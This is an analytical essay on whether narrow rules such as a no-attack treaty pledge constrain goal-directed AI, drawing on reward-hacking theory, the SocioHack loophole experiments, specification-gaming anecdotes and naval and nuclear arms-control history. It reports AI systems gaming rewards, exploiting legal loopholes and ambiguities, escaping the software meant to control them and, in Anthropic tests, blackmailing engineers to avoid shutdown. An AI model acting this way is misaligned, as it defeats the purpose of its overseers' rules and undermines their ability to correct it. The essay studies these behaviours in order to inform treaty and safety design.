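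A theorem by Marklund and colleagues sets a minimum on how many bits of information an objective must contain about what its designer wants. The minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome most likely to be within its reach. This factor matters because the agent may be unable to reach the acceptable outcome it was given and then need another. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

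Those sizes are illustrations, and the minimum can be much smaller. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, and the best chance of reaching a given outcome is one in a million. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel. This is still only a minimum, but it is not prohibitive. The strong conclusion therefore depends on the claim that acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. That may be right for an AI that is supposed to make the world go well, but a neighboring state that asks only for independence may find many more outcomes acceptable.

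The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and they argue that the second factor would probably stay large. The objectives they study depend only on outcomes, whereas a no-attack pledge restricts the AI's actions, so the theorem does not cover the pledge directly. It does apply to the goal that the pledge leaves in place.

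Proofs in formal models also establish that limiting capability can make a poor objective useful. The limit is an adjustable penalty that keeps the system close to its default behavior. However little information the objective can contain, some combination of objective and penalty strength does better than the untrained system, as long as the default behaviors are not all equally good. The proof doesn't give a way to find that strength.

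### Rules that rank plans wrongly

A narrow prohibition can also make the worse of two plans look better. Suppose a treaty body subtracts one point for each attack. Buying the neighbor's entire grid would lose no points, and one failed intrusion into a ministry's mail server would lose one, even though the neighbor would much prefer the failed intrusion.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two scoring rules hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A policy is a way of choosing actions in every situation. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally. If the robot scores points only for the attic and the bedroom, its score never reverses the person's preferences. If it scores points only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic than for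 cleaning the other two rooms, although the person prefers the reverse. Leaving things out is safe in this example as long as everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing included.

If the harms are additive, the two cases in the table give opposite results on this test. When the other routes work without force, the omitted harms total 190, compared with 100 for attack, so a rule that counts only attacks is hackable. When the other routes need force, the omitted harms total 75, and the rule never prefers a worse plan to a better one.

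Skalse and colleagues prove that omissions like these are no longer harmless when an agent can vary its behavior continuously. Suppose the treaty's rule and the neighbor's values agree on the best policy and the worst. An agent can mix these two policies, so that a 40% mixture follows the best with 40% probability and the worst otherwise. Suppose a third policy scores the same as a 40% mixture under the treaty's rule and a 70% mixture under the neighbor's values. A 55% mixture then beats the third policy under the treaty's rule and loses to it under the neighbor's values. Such reversals can occur unless the rule and the values rank every policy identically, or one of them treats all policies as equal. The theorem extends to policies that never mix in this way, and to sets containing only nearly optimal policies.

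A state can buy 10% of a grid or 60% of it, and can spend a little or a lot on a campaign, so the continuous case seems the right one. Any rule short of the neighbor's complete preferences will then misrank some pair of plans. This has less bearing on safety than it appears to. The definition also counts pleasant surprises as failures, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. A hackable rule may never cause harm in practice. The neighbor needs V(F) to be low, not a correct ranking of all plans, and a rule may misorder a hundred plans that are all tolerable. The rival's AI also pursues its own goal and treats the pledge as a limit, rather than trying to maximize the treaty's score.

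A looser definition comes closer to what the neighbor needs. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it, a scoring rule is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse, by the true standard, than some reference policy. If the reference is the present relationship between the two states, the neighbor would ask whether the rival's best permitted plan leaves the neighbor worse off than it is today.

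A scoring rule is harmless here if it never reverses the neighbor's preferences, but ranks the policies differently and does not treat them all as equal. For a finite set of policies, a harmless rule always exists if the policies do not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. Skalse and colleagues' original theorem omitted the condition about the line, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it. If a rival has only two policies and the neighbor prefers one of them, any other scoring rule must agree with the neighbor, disagree, or treat the two as equal, so no harmless rule exists. Even when a harmless rule exists, it may be no simpler than the neighbor's full preferences, and "never attack" may not qualify.

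### Why the parties leave gaps

Experience with contracts suggests that gaps in a treaty are normal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give AI systems with contracts that fail to cover every case. Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee every event, drafting more terms takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. The parties may also expect to renegotiate once they know more, and someone with private information may keep quiet about a missing case because raising it would reveal the information.

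All of these reasons apply to treaties, especially the last. A government whose AI has found a permitted route to dominance has a strong incentive not to propose banning it. Any renegotiation also starts from the existing terms, so a neighbor that wants to close a gap may have to compensate the rival for giving it up. A rival that expects this can invest in the gap to demand more compensation.

Ordinary contracts work because institutions fill their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns points for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same written contract walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she could lose her job or reputation, or have to pay for the damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult norms outside the contract.

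International law has some equivalents, such as the rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that states must interpret a treaty in light of its object and purpose. But the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states have consented, and a powerful state may ignore the judgment. The economic theory of contracts suggests another response: deciding in advance who has authority when the text gives no answer. Sovereign states normally each decide for themselves. A treaty could instead send new kinds of action to a joint commission, although a rival that planned to use the gaps would resist this most.

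The comparison also fails because two rival governments don't share a goal. Designers and their AI are supposed to share one, so any differences between their goals are accidental.

### Certifying that a plan is allowed

V(F) also assumes that someone can tell which plans are in F. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studied a gatekeeper who reads programs and decides whether to run them. The gatekeeper may have unlimited time, but every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a rule of the form "never do this", watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can certify every program that complies. The proof uses a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and performs the forbidden act only if it finds one. It is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no method can settle that for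 every puzzle.

The result concerns breach rather than substitution and describes the worst case. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle came from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper, not typical ones. A hostile laboratory might build such programs. A time limit makes the question decidable, so "no attack for ten years" is easier in principle to check than "never". But for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole period. Pérez-Acle also proves that any reliable list of approved programs leaves out some that comply, and that the shortest of these is at most slightly longer than the list. For states, this would mean that a list of permitted activities always excludes some harmless ones.

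### When a finite list is enough

A finite list can bound a rival that has few options, because negotiators can check every plan and calculate V(F) directly. This works only for very simple systems. An agent with two actions in each of two situations has four fixed policies, but one with ten actions in each of ten situations has ten billion. An interceptor system might be simple enough, but an AI that runs much of an economy would meet the conditions under which Yudkowsky expects patches to keep failing.

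In a large option space, banning a single step c is enough if every plan that scores above the tolerable level includes it. The ban then brings V(F) down to that level, and nobody has to list the plans. Nuclear safeguards rely on such a step, since every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Force has the same role in the table's last column. The negotiators must still show that the step is necessary. A claim based on physics will probably hold up better against a capable AI than one based on how states have gained power so far.

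A limit on resources or capability can also bound a rival even if no one foresees its plans. If a plan's value is proportional to the computing power behind it, halving the computing power would lower the 80 points from growth to 40. A limit on speed would give the neighbor time to notice a new route and negotiate a patch. These limits also reduce the AI's useful work, so states that want the benefits of AI may refuse them.

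States could also agree on a rule broad enough to cover every route, such as a promise that the rival's AI will do nothing to reduce the neighbor's independence. V(F) would be low by definition, but the promise would forbid much ordinary trade and investment. Very broad rules can also forbid the right action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the robot's boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, and that it must break the vase to deliver them in time. A rule to change as little as possible would then stop the robot from breaking the vase, and the equipment would reach the patients too late.

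Pérez-Acle's work suggests a way to make a broad rule less burdensome. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it can allow or refuse the cases in between. Two governments might agree that food, medicine and existing trade must continue and that attacks and coups must not happen, and then accept some arbitrary decisions about the rest. They would still have to consider the combined effect of permitted actions. Each sale of medicine might be harmless, but a neighbor that came to buy all its medicine from the rival would be easy to coerce.

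## Experiments on AI models that face rules and a goal

The rival's best permitted plan matters only if someone finds it. V(F) assumes a perfect search, but a real AI model may overlook good plans or avoid a loophole because using it would defeat the rule's purpose. Researchers can test for both by giving a model a goal and a set of rules, then observing what it does when the rules block its first plan.

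### Loopholes in 72 simulated rule systems

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to Yudkowsky's story about patches. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings in which an actor tries to score well under written regulations. Thirty-two come from real regulations whose loopholes people exploited until the authorities closed them, such as an American rule on share sales by company insiders. The researchers removed the later amendments and kept them as an answer key. For another 20, a language model wrote new regulations around a known type of loophole, and human annotators refined them. The last 20 retell these in invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

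Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, receives the regulation, the scoring rules and the patches so far, and writes a plan in ordinary language. It is not told to look for loopholes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulates society. It decides which actions on a hidden list the plan amounts to, applies a fixed description of how the setting responds, and adds up the points. After each round of six plans, reinforcement learning adjusts Qwen's weights so that the kinds of plan that earned a high reward become more likely. Gemini then writes a patch for every loophole that worked, and Qwen receives the longer list of patches in the next round.

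A plan that breaks a patch earns zero. A plan that obeys every patch earns 0.5, or 1 if it also beats the best score so far. It can earn up to 1 more for its rank among the valid plans in its round, so the maximum reward is 2.

Liu and colleagues measured recall and precision on the real regulations. Recall is the share of historical amendments for which Qwen found the loophole that the amendment closed. Precision is the share of Qwen's strategies that exploited some loophole in the answer key. They compared reinforcement learning with three methods that also use 60 plans per setting but don't change the model's weights.

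| Method | Recall | Precision | Distinct strategies that match no historical amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One batch of 60 plans, with no new patches | 53.75% | 84.34% | not given |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 11.3% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and varies earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 10.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with the growing list of patches | 61.25% | 90.85% | 12.8% |

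A model that nobody had asked to cheat rediscovered about three-fifths of the loopholes that regulators had taken years to close. But it could already find most of them before training, since a single batch of plans from the original model covered more than half.

Only part of the recall resembles substitution. The first strategy that reinforcement learning found in each setting already covered 44.37% of the amendments on average, because one plan can exploit several loopholes at once. The other 17 points came later, as the patches accumulated. The single batch gained 20 points between its first and last strategies without any new patches, so the rise alone doesn't show that patches pushed Qwen toward substitutes. Prompting with the same growing list but no learning gave the worst recall. Liu and colleagues conclude that the search keeps finding new strategies because the weights are updated,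 not because of the patches alone. If so, it matters a lot whether a state trains its AI on results achieved under the treaty, which the no-attack pledge does not prevent.

Memory may also explain some of the success, because the historical loopholes are public and Qwen has probably read about many of them. But Qwen could not have read about the invented worlds, and it still found about half of the loopholes there, with 52.10% recall after reinforcement learning and 60.60% from the single batch. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in these worlds to their design, in which the exploitable rules cluster around a planted loophole that a model finds early. The best saved version of the model trained on real regulations scored more than 15 points higher on the invented worlds than a model trained on them directly, though picking the best version inflates the result. A state that trains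 its AI to do well under domestic regulation might therefore also get a system that is good at finding gaps in treaties.

The share of novel loopholes deserves less weight, because a strategy counts as novel if it matches no amendment in the answer key, whether or not it would work. Gemini rated the strategies' feasibility from 1 to 4, and those from reinforcement learning averaged 2.8 on the real regulations and 1.9 in the invented worlds, where the share of novel strategies was much higher, at 32.6%.

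Four other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes after the same training. The usual safeguards did little to prevent this. When Liu and colleagues told the model to hack the system and find a loophole, it often refused, but when they gave it a score to maximize, it almost never refused. Asked afterward to criticize its own strategies, it flagged 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. An official who wants a way around the pledge might get one just by asking for the best result under the rules.

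### What happened as patches piled up

The main experiment ran for ten rounds. Liu and colleagues extended it to 100 rounds in five settings, which better represents a long search for ways around a list of prohibitions.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (counting from 0) | Plans that passed in the last round | Historical amendments matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
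| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

With airline tickets, Qwen got its best score in the first of 100 rounds, before it faced any new patches. With credit cards, its best score came in the second round. In these settings, the patches plausibly lowered V(F), the value of the best plan still open to the model.

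The procurement setting is more worrying for a negotiator. Qwen's best score there came halfway through the run, after Gemini had begun adding patches. A ban can't raise V(F), so unless Gemini scored inconsistently, a plan at least that good must have existed from the start, and Qwen missed it for 50 rounds. Anyone who judged the regulation by the plans from the first 49 rounds would have thought it safer than it was.

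By the last round, no plan passed in four of the five settings. Liu and colleagues still see the long run as a warning, because new loopholes kept appearing until the end and later plans that scored poorly often kept the old exploit, reworded to fit the patches more closely. They saw this with drug patents and credit cards, and attribute it to patches that banned the visible way of earning points but left the underlying mechanism in place.

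That is a fair reading of the model's behavior, but a neighboring state would care more about the scores, because a plan that keeps the old mechanism but earns little has not achieved much. On this evidence, a long enough list of rules can make a fixed model's search less and less successful, though this took between 12 and 58 new rules per setting. The pass rate of zero might also mean that the rules had come to forbid ordinary conduct. Unlike a party to a treaty, Qwen's opponent could add a patch after every round without asking for consent.

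In a separate test, Liu and colleagues pooled the strategies from the different methods and had Gemini close the most common surviving loophole in each of five rounds. The strategies from reinforcement learning lasted much longer than those from evolutionary search, many of which failed together after a few patches. Each setting also deducts points for bad outcomes, for example 100 points if a social media platform suspends the actor's account. These deductions deter a plan only if it risks causing such an outcome. When Liu and colleagues made them up to 20 times larger, Qwen took longer to find its first loophole but ended up finding about as many.

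In the drug patent setting, the order of the patches resembled the history of the law. American law once let the maker of a brand-name drug sue over patents to delay a cheaper generic version repeatedly, by 30 months each time. The first patch closed this loophole, as Congress did in 2003. The next ones restricted deals in which the brand-name company pays its competitor to stay off the market. The Supreme Court opened such deals to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches matched bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. Liu and colleagues call the match a tendency, not a guarantee, and Qwen may already have known the history.

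They suggest that governments could use the same method to test draft regulations before adopting them. Treaty negotiators could also have their own AI pursue dominance under a draft pledge in simulation and see how well it does. Since five models under identical training found between 46% and 61% of the known loopholes, the result would be a lower bound on how well an AI could do under the pledge. It would be least informative about a rival with a better model.

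### What the simulation leaves out

SocioHack rewards Qwen for the behavior the experiment was meant to detect, because the patches list Qwen's earlier successes. The results therefore show that a model can find substitutes when training rewards it for doing so, but not that it would look for them unprompted.

This gap matters most for a misaligned AI, which would have to look for substitutes on its own initiative, because officials can tell an obedient AI to look for them.

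The other weakness is that a language model, Gemini, simulates society and can recognize only the actions on its list. Human annotators accepted its reading of the plans in 89.8% of their judgments, and in 85.9% when it had recorded at least one action. Gemini also labeled which strategies matched which amendments. Its labels agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, although the two original annotators agreed with each other on only 83.

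Liu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen had merely learned Gemini's preferences. They showed Qwen pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. Qwen was right 53.7% of the time, little better than chance, and mostly picked whichever plan came first. This is some evidence that it had not merely learned those preferences, but a model can learn through training to produce plans that score well without being able to predict the scores when asked.

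In the simulation, anyone fighting back can only add rules, whereas a real neighbor has other ways to respond. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage. They did not test the most capable commercial models or agents that use tools.

The paper's showcase example also mixes substitution with concealment, which a treaty would need to keep apart. In the airline setting, a traveler earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. Qwen's plan was to look for "hidden city" tickets, where a flight with an onward connection costs less than a flight to the connecting city, and to get off early. The plan included taking only hand luggage, because checked bags would travel on without the passenger, and not linking such bookings to a frequent flyer account. Buying the cheaper ticket is substitution if the rules don't forbid it. Not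 linking the account makes the traveler harder to catch, which is closer to concealing a breach. The plan matched nine of the ten historical amendments, so the recall figures count some evasion of enforcement as well as compliance with the letter of the rules.

### Creating the exception

An AI can also do what a rule forbids without breaking the rule, by first creating the circumstances in which an exception applies. Alcaraz (2026) studies this as norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that must obey norms. The term covers any case in which an agent formally adheres to a norm but uses a loophole to get around its purpose. As a human example, Alcaraz mentions the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which some attribute partly to people wanting permission to go outside.

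The thesis illustrates the idea with a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts. The one exception is that the player may eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defense. Eating ghosts also earns points, so an agent that maximizes its score has a reason to seek out orange ghosts, although the exception is meant only as a last resort.

For a program to check this, Alcaraz needs a test of who caused the exception. An agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. Using an exception is then acceptable, roughly, in two situations. Either something outside the agent caused it and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal, or the agent caused it while pursuing another legitimate goal that it couldn't have reached otherwise.

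Alcaraz tested agents in six small cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it lingers at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds. In another, a household may buy power from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool, so it uses slightly less so that it can buy cheap power and store it. An agent that simply maximized its reward behaved as intended in only one of the six cases, where an obstacle blocked a self-driving car's road and there was no other route.

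The remedies rank the agent's aims in strict order. The simplest version first minimizes outright violations, then minimizes the use of exceptions the agent created, and only then considers reward. It behaved as intended in four of the six cases. A version that also looks for a fully compliant route to the goal succeeded in five, and one that excuses exceptions created in pursuit of a second legitimate goal succeeded in all six.

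These worlds are tiny and fully predictable, and Alcaraz decided what the right answer was. The last two versions differ on a case where the household uses less than its share because it is giving energy to its neighbors, and so becomes entitled to buy from the grid. Alcaraz thinks the household should be allowed to both give energy away and buy it, but concedes that others may disagree. This leniency would be dangerous between states, because a hostile government can nearly always name a second, respectable goal for whatever it did to create the exception.

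The no-attack pledge has no exceptions, so an AI can't use this route as long as the word "never" remains. Governments would probably press for a self-defense exception. An AI ordered to seize a border region could then benefit if the neighbor fired first, and it could help bring that about without attacking anybody. Alcaraz's remedy would require the rival to build the responsibility test into its own AI. The thesis also excludes malicious agents that lie about their intentions, and it leaves open the case where two agents create exceptions for each other.

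### Agents that met a patched rule

Laboratory reports are less controlled evidence, but they describe systems that were not part of a study of loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders. Most are new accounts from the researchers involved.

In one account, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, boxes and ramps. An early version of the playground had no edge, and the hiders, who got a head start, learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever, always blocking the seekers' view. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for going outside them. The agents then learned to barricade rooms with boxes and to climb over walls with ramps, much as the researchers had hoped. Later the agents found faults in the simulator's physics. The seekers climbed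 onto boxes and "surfed" them into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders pushed ramps out through the corners of the boundary wall.

The patch against running away worked, and nothing like it came back. Later strategies were quite different from the blocked one. For a time, the hiders' most effective new method was a legitimate one, building a good fort. The exploits appeared only after several rounds of competition had exhausted the simpler strategies.

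Whether a case from the strategy game StarCraft II shows substitution depends on the order of events. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that regenerate. The agents learned to leave weakened enemies alive, let the shields recover, and hit them again. Dharna and colleagues also describe agents that ran outside the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took control of the team and fought quite well, which earned the agents their reward. Jakob Foerster, who supplied the account, places this escape in the first experiments, where the agents received no reward for damage. On his account, the agents found a different weakness under a different reward rather than replacing a blocked plan. The collection instead places the escape after the researchers had fixed the shield exploit,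 which would make it a case of substitution.

The clearest link between capability and new loopholes comes from NetHack, a dungeon game. One task asks an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Researchers guided the agent with a language model's judgments of what counts as progress, and it succeeded 40% of the time. It did so by staying on the first level and hunting for a yellow mold to eat. The mold causes hallucinations in which every monster keeps changing its appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same environment, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance made the search more powerful. The rule had not changed, but the agent could find more plans, which is when Yudkowsky expects old patches to fail.

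In one case, a single prohibition was enough. A reinforcement learning agent learned to control the superheated gas in a fusion reactor with magnetic coils. It kept the gas stable partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a dangerous mechanical strain on the machine. After the physicists asked the team never to do this again, the team removed those coils from the agent's controls and retrained it. The new agent did the job without the strain. The ban worked because the agent had a short, known list of controls and the remaining coils were good enough for the task.

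These accounts don't show how often AI systems behave in these ways, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising and would have left out systems that simply followed a rule.

### Whether models follow a rule's purpose

Unlike the agents in these games, language models can recognize what a rule's designers wanted, at least when asked. Experiments in legal philosophy use short stories in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. In one, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand new shoes breaks the rule as written but keeps the floor clean, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet follows the rule as written but dirties the floor. People consider both wording and purpose when they judge whether someone has broken the rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that earlier studies found very high correlations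 between language models' and people's judgments of some of these stories.

A state that buys up its neighbor's power grid follows the wording of a no-attack pledge but defeats its purpose, like the barefoot visitor. The experiments on judgment suggest that a model would recognize this, but they don't show what it would do if its instructions favored the purchase.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models instructions that conflicted with what a user wanted, and made the user's request ambiguous. The models tended to choose whichever reading suited their instructions. Some scenarios depended on how the parts of a sentence group together. In one, the model had to minimize a tax bill under an ambiguous statute, and in another it had to maximize its reward in a game with ambiguous rules. A treaty could contain the same kind of ambiguity. If it protected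 "ports and power stations that serve the armed forces", an AI ordered to gain an advantage could apply the last five words to the ports as well and treat every civilian port as unprotected.

These results suggest that understanding a rule's purpose does little to stop a model from working around the rule when the rule conflicts with its goal. To exploit an ambiguity, a model has to notice both readings and work out which one helps it, and a better understanding of the intended meaning may make that easier.

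Training can affect whether a model follows its rules or pursues its goal, and the most encouraging evidence of this comes from recent work at the AI company Anthropic. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step between a model's initial training on general text and its later training in good conduct. In this step, the model reads synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a written statement of how it should behave. Two models given identical training in good conduct could then end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment, meaning harmful acts that a model chooses for itself while working on a task.

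Anthropic put models from many developers into fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports on the company's later attempt to reduce such misconduct by teaching its Claude models principles. Anthropic trained them on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the conduct the company wants, and on stories about a well-behaved AI. This material was unrelated to the test scenarios, yet it cut the misconduct by more than a factor of three.

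Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a second-hand summary, gives figures for a blackmail test. Training on examples of good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and including the ethical reasoning behind those responses lowered it to 3%. According to the summary, training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice to people with ethical dilemmas also worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. If these figures are right, a model that learns the reasons for good conduct extends it to unlisted cases much better than one that learns only the right answers.

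An AI would need that ability to treat a purchase of the neighbor's grid as contrary to a no-attack pledge. But these tests measured blackmail, which no reasonable reading of the rules would permit, so they are mostly evidence about breach. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded what their operators had authorized were also breaches, and they provide little evidence about substitution. Anthropic was also testing its own models and its own training methods, and even a 3% rate is far from "never".

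More importantly, Anthropic wanted its models to generalize in this way. A government that meant to honor the pledge could use the same method, with documents about why the two states agreed to it. A government that meant to honor only the wording could instead write documents that describe the pledge as a narrow technical commitment and praise clever compliance. The finding by Li and colleagues suggests that such documents could change how the AI extends the rule to new cases, even if all later training was the same. Inspectors who examined only the later training would then see no difference between the two systems.

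## What states did when treaties barred one means

In the experiments on language models, software determined what counted as success and the stakes were imaginary. States have faced narrow prohibitions with their own security at risk, and they employ engineers and lawyers to work out what a treaty still allows. If a goal-directed actor replaces a blocked plan with the nearest permitted one, the history of arms control should contain examples.

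States do switch to means a treaty allows, but a government that dislikes a treaty can also cheat, or give notice and leave. Accounts of famous loopholes often confuse cheating and withdrawal with substitution.

### Versailles and the pocket battleship

After the First World War the victors limited Germany's forces in the Treaty of Versailles. The stated aim of its military clauses (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses*, 1919) was to allow all nations to limit their armaments. They capped the army at 100,000 men, banned tanks and poison gas, and left the field army 288 guns and howitzers, none larger than 10.5 cm. The navy could keep six old battleships but no submarines. Replacement battleships could not exceed 10,000 tons, less than half the size of any battleship Britain kept in the 1920s.

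The Treaty of Versailles limited new German warships to a size that should have been useful for little beyond coastal defense. German designers saved weight by welding the hull and by making other parts lighter. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, this let them add armor and guns until the ship's striking power was comparable to a battleship's. The first of these "pocket battleships", the *Deutschland*, was launched in 1931 with six 28 cm guns. She was faster than most battleships and more heavily armed than any cruiser able to catch her.

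The *Deutschland* class is the standard example of a treaty loophole, but it also involved cheating. The *Deutschland* exceeded the tonnage limit by roughly 600 tons, and her sister ship *Admiral Graf Spee* by more than 2,000. Building a small ship around big guns was substitution, because the replacement clause capped tonnage but not gun caliber. However, the designers would have had to give up some armor, speed or firepower if Germany had not breached the treaty by declaring a false tonnage.

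Rockets are a clearer example. The army clauses of the Treaty of Versailles limited guns by number and caliber but didn't mention rockets, which nobody in 1919 could use for long-range bombardment. Around 1930 the German army's weapons office began developing them, and in 1932 it hired the engineer Wernher von Braun. This work eventually produced the V-2, a weapon the treaty's drafters had not imagined. It carried about a ton of explosive some 300 km, more than twice as far as any gun of the First World War could fire.

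The gap in the Treaty of Versailles only partly explains Germany's rocket program. It made the early work legal, but the army was also secretly training tank crews in the Soviet Union, in breach of the treaty, so it may not have cared much about legality. The V-2 first flew successfully in 1942, seven years after Germany openly renounced the treaty's military clauses.

Article 191 forbade building or acquiring submarines "in Germany", which left room to build them abroad. From 1922 the German navy financed a design bureau in the Netherlands, and foreign shipyards built submarines to its designs, including a Finnish boat that served as the prototype for a German class. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have a fleet 35% the size of Britain's, with a higher limit of 45% for submarines. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days later, so it must have started building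 in secret before the agreement.

The Treaty of Versailles failed in its purpose, but substitution was not the main reason. According to the State Department's notes, Germany had been building a navy for several years regardless of the treaty, and in March 1935 it openly introduced conscription and began an air program. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that other governments knew of the violations but lacked the political will to act. They conclude that an adversary's political goals are a bigger problem than its weapons. This seems right for Versailles, since a mass army could have overturned the European balance of power and three pocket battleships could not.

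### Battleships, cruisers and carriers

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was an agreement among victors of the First World War. Its stated aims were to help maintain peace and to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The treaty capped total replacement battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

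The Washington treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. All five navies it covered soon built cruisers at or near this maximum, which was much larger than most cruisers of the time. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit to their number. The London treaty of 1930 set one for three of the navies, allowing the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12. France and Italy did not accept these limits, and each built seven.

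The London treaty's new limits led to another substitute. The treaty put cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches in a separate category, so Japan designed the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, on mountings that it could later exchange for 8-inch ones, and did so after the treaties had expired. The United States answered with large cruisers that carried fifteen 6-inch guns. The treaty also exempted small warships under 600 tons, and Japan built one class of these too heavily armed to be stable. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, and most of her crew died.

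States cheated on these limits too. Japan declared a much lower tonnage for the *Mogami* than its real one, and several navies built cruisers somewhat over 10,000 tons. But the limits ended because Japan withdrew lawfully, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. When they expired at the end of 1936, Japan was free to build the giant battleship *Yamato*. By 1938 other navies suspected that Japan was exceeding 35,000 tons, and they raised their own limit to 45,000.

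For fourteen years, though, the treaties achieved their main purpose fairly well. The powers scrapped or canceled dozens of battleships. The London agreement, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also barred them from beginning replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936. The race in cruisers was much smaller than the one it replaced. The London agreement limited 8-inch cruisers to 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan, or between 28% and 34% of their battleship allowances. Cruisers also could not do a battleship's job, since an 8-inch shell weighs only about an eighth as much as a 16-inch one.

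Aircraft carriers complicate this favorable verdict. The Washington treaty let each navy convert two large ships into carriers instead of scrapping them, within a cap on total carrier tonnage. Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when carriers were replacing battleships as the decisive warships. The negotiators had knowingly permitted this option, largely to save money, but in 1922 they could not judge how valuable it would become.

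### Nuclear tests go underground

The 1963 test ban forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Because of a dispute over inspections, it forbids underground explosions only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. This made underground testing the obvious substitute. The treaty's aims, according to its preamble, are to eventually end all nuclear weapon tests and to end radioactive contamination of the environment.

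The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty barred nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded more than 400 nuclear devices above ground or under water. Afterward they carried out well over a thousand more tests, all underground, and on average the United States tested more often than before. This substitution was expected, since the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a vigorous underground program a condition of their support for the treaty.

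The Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded as an environmental measure but did little to limit weapons development. The average person's annual radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at roughly a tenth of a millisievert, a small percentage of the natural background dose, and had fallen by more than nine-tenths by the end of the century. France and China, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Underground testing, which the treaty still allowed, was expensive and unsuitable for the largest bombs, but it worked well for the smaller warheads that the United States and the Soviet Union came to want, including those that let one missile strike several targets.

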